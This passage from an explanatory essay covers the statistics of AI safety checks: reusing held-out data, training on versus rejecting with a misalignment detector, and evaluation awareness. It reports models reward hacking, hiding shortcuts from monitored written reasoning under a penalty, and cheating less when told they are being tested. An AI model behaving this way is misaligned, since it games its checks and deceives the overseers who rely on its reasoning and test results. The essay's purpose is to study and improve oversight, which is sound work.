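If the programmes really do differ, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than measured. With 100 programmes whose true effects vary as much as the measurement errors do, the top reading is about 3.5 points above the average, and half of that lead is luck. The ministry can shrink the reading toward the average, as with the state exam results, or audit the winner again with new pupils, since the luck that helped it win won't carry over to the new reading. Measuring one programme again also costs much less than measuring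 all 100 more precisely.

### Reusing held-out data

If the ministry had listed its 100 programmes before collecting any data, it could have allowed for the number of comparisons by requiring stronger evidence from each. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that the theory of statistical inference assumes such a fixed list, but in practice people decide what to test next after seeing some results.

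This can weaken a test far more than picking the best of a fixed list does. Suppose a developer wants to detect reward hacks and has 1,000 held-out programs, half of them hacks. The developer tries 100 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with hacking, such as whether a program has an even number of blank lines. Each feature agrees with the correct label about half the time, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The best of them looks about 54 percent accurate, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for 100 attempts.

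Now the developer reverses every feature that did worse than chance and combines all 100 in a vote. On the same 1,000 programs, the vote is right about 60 percent of the time. That is more than six standard errors above chance, so it would still be significant after a correction for 101 attempts. Yet on new programs the vote would be right only half the time. The correction fails because the developer used the results of the first 100 tests to design the last detector.

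*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing held-out data safely. The analyst can do anything with a separate training set, but can only use the algorithm to check whether an average computed there also holds in the held-out set. If the two averages are close, the algorithm only confirms that they are. If they differ by too much, it returns the held-out average with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. The analyst therefore learns very little about the quirks of the held-out sample and can't build a detector that exploits them.

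A related argument by Dwork and colleagues explains why short answers are safer. Suppose a check has probability *β* of giving a misleading result for any lever chosen in advance. If everything the optimizer has learned from the same data fits into *k* bits, it can have led to at most 2*ᵏ* different choices, so

```
chance of a misleading result for the chosen lever ≤ 2ᵏ·β
```

If *β* is one in a million, ten pass-or-fail answers raise the limit to about one in a thousand, and after twenty the formula guarantees nothing. But a long run of passes contains little information. If an analyst asks 1,000 questions and at most one gets the answer "fail", recording which one failed, if any, takes only about 10 bits. A second method in the same paper, SparseValidate, relies on this.

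Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size *n* of the held-out set, as long as the number of the analyst's results that fail to hold up does not exceed a limit that grows with *n*². An honest analyst who mostly asks about real patterns may never reach that limit. An optimizer that keeps proposing levers that exploit chance will reach it much faster, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit as the method's main restriction. Better algorithms cannot remove such limits altogether. According to *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), other researchers have shown inherent statistical and computational barriers to preventing false discoveries when each test depends on earlier ones.

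All of this protects only against chance, which is the more serious limitation for anyone testing whether an effect ran through the goal. The reusable holdout keeps a reading close to what the same measure would show in the whole population. If guessing strategies raise audit scores across that population, Thresholdout will correctly confirm that they do. It would not catch the 20 programmes that fool every multiple-choice audit.

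### Rejecting, choosing and training

How much information a check gives the optimizer depends on how people use the result. A developer who tests one finished model, and abandons the project if it fails, uses one bit of information. A developer who trains 100 models and keeps the one with the best result uses up to 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). A developer who trains on the check uses its result perhaps many thousands of times, each time changing the model in whatever direction improves the result.

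The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that training on a check differs in kind from using it to reject models. In its example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI system, meaning one that pursues the aims they intended. Only 10 percent of the ideas work. The developers also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail, but a tiny change to any misaligned model that fails would let it pass.

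If the developers penalise failing the test during training, the post expects a model that passes to be aligned only about 10 percent of the time. Training will mostly turn misaligned models that the test can detect into misaligned models that it can't. If they instead keep the test until the end, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea drawn at random, the result is much better:

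```
P(aligned | passes) = 0.10·0.90 / (0.10·0.90 + 0.90·0.10) = 50%
```

The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. Stopping strangers and asking them will probably turn one up. But if the searcher puts the sentence on a poster and offers a million pounds for a translation, the first passer-by with a translation app will claim the prize, whether or not they speak French.

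The 50 percent follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule. The post acknowledges that the 10 percent can't be derived this way, because nobody can say exactly how a penalty will change the course of training. It is a guess about a test that is trivial to get around. A test that was harder to fool than to satisfy honestly could push training towards aligned models.

The 50 percent figure also holds only if each new attempt is a fresh random draw. In practice, developers try ideas similar to those that did well on the test, and they usually want the highest possible score, not just a pass. According to the post, this can overfit to the test, but overfitting to validation data is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data. Better odds also require training more models. In the example, only 18 percent of models pass, so developers have to train between five and six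 on average to get one that does.

One reader objected that the ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently, since many would work if alignment turned out to be easy and almost none would if it turned out to be hard. In the extreme case, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, so knowing only that a model passed leaves the chance that it is aligned at 10 percent. The number of earlier failures changes that estimate. If the first model passes, it has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 percent, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1 percent. Anyone who reports that a model passed a check should therefore also report how many earlier models failed it.

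The benefit of rejecting models that fail also depends on the test and on the share of models that are aligned to begin with. If that share is 1 percent and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting failures raises the chance of alignment to just 2 percent, according to the post's calculation.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating training measures and validation measures as separate kinds of thing. Almost everything in a training objective already correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers have to decide which checks to train on and which to hold back. The checks they hold back determine how well they can measure the result and how often they have to retrain.

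Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the developers have two checks, each with the 90 percent accuracy above and with independent errors. If they keep both out of training, a model that passes both is aligned 90 percent of the time, but they need to train about 11 models to get one. If they instead train on one check, suppose this raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 30 percent but makes that check useless for testing. A model that passes the remaining check is then aligned 79 percent of the time, but the developers need to train only about three models to get one, so some would reasonably choose this option.

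But it depends on the remaining check working as well as before. If training also teaches misaligned models to pass that check 30 percent of the time instead of 10, the figure drops from 79 percent to 56. Developers can look for this by training against one check and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misbehaviour. The same problem can arise without training, because a long enough search also finds ways to raise the proxy that a check overlooks, much as more search steps often widened the worst gaps in *SpecBench*.

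### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to check whether the answer came from an honest attempt. This is one of the few checks that can directly show how a model reached a high score. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

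The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning of training to 36.4 percent by the end, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features that usually accompany hacking became 26 percent more common.

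If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while hacking rose by about a quarter.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Both conclusions come from a small experiment that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

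### Behaviour that differs under test

A model can also pass a check because it recognises that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a model often considers that it may be under test. This matters only if the model then acts differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

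Some models cheat less when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a difference as large as Fable 5.2's would matter to an evaluator. A model that cheats 34 percent of the time has less than a 2 percent chance of getting through ten independent attempts without cheating, while one that cheats 7 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance.

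Rejecting models that fail makes this worse. Models that behave well only when they detect a test will pass every test they can detect, so they make up a growing share of the misaligned models that survive, like the 20 programmes that fooled every multiple-choice audit.

Awareness of being tested does not always make models look better than they are, so evaluators cannot treat a test result as a best case. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct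 and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

How often a model suspects a test is a poor guide to how far to correct the result. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema cites an internal audit in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

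Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the difference between tests and real use. This requires records of the model in real use, which developers don't have when deciding whether to release a new model.
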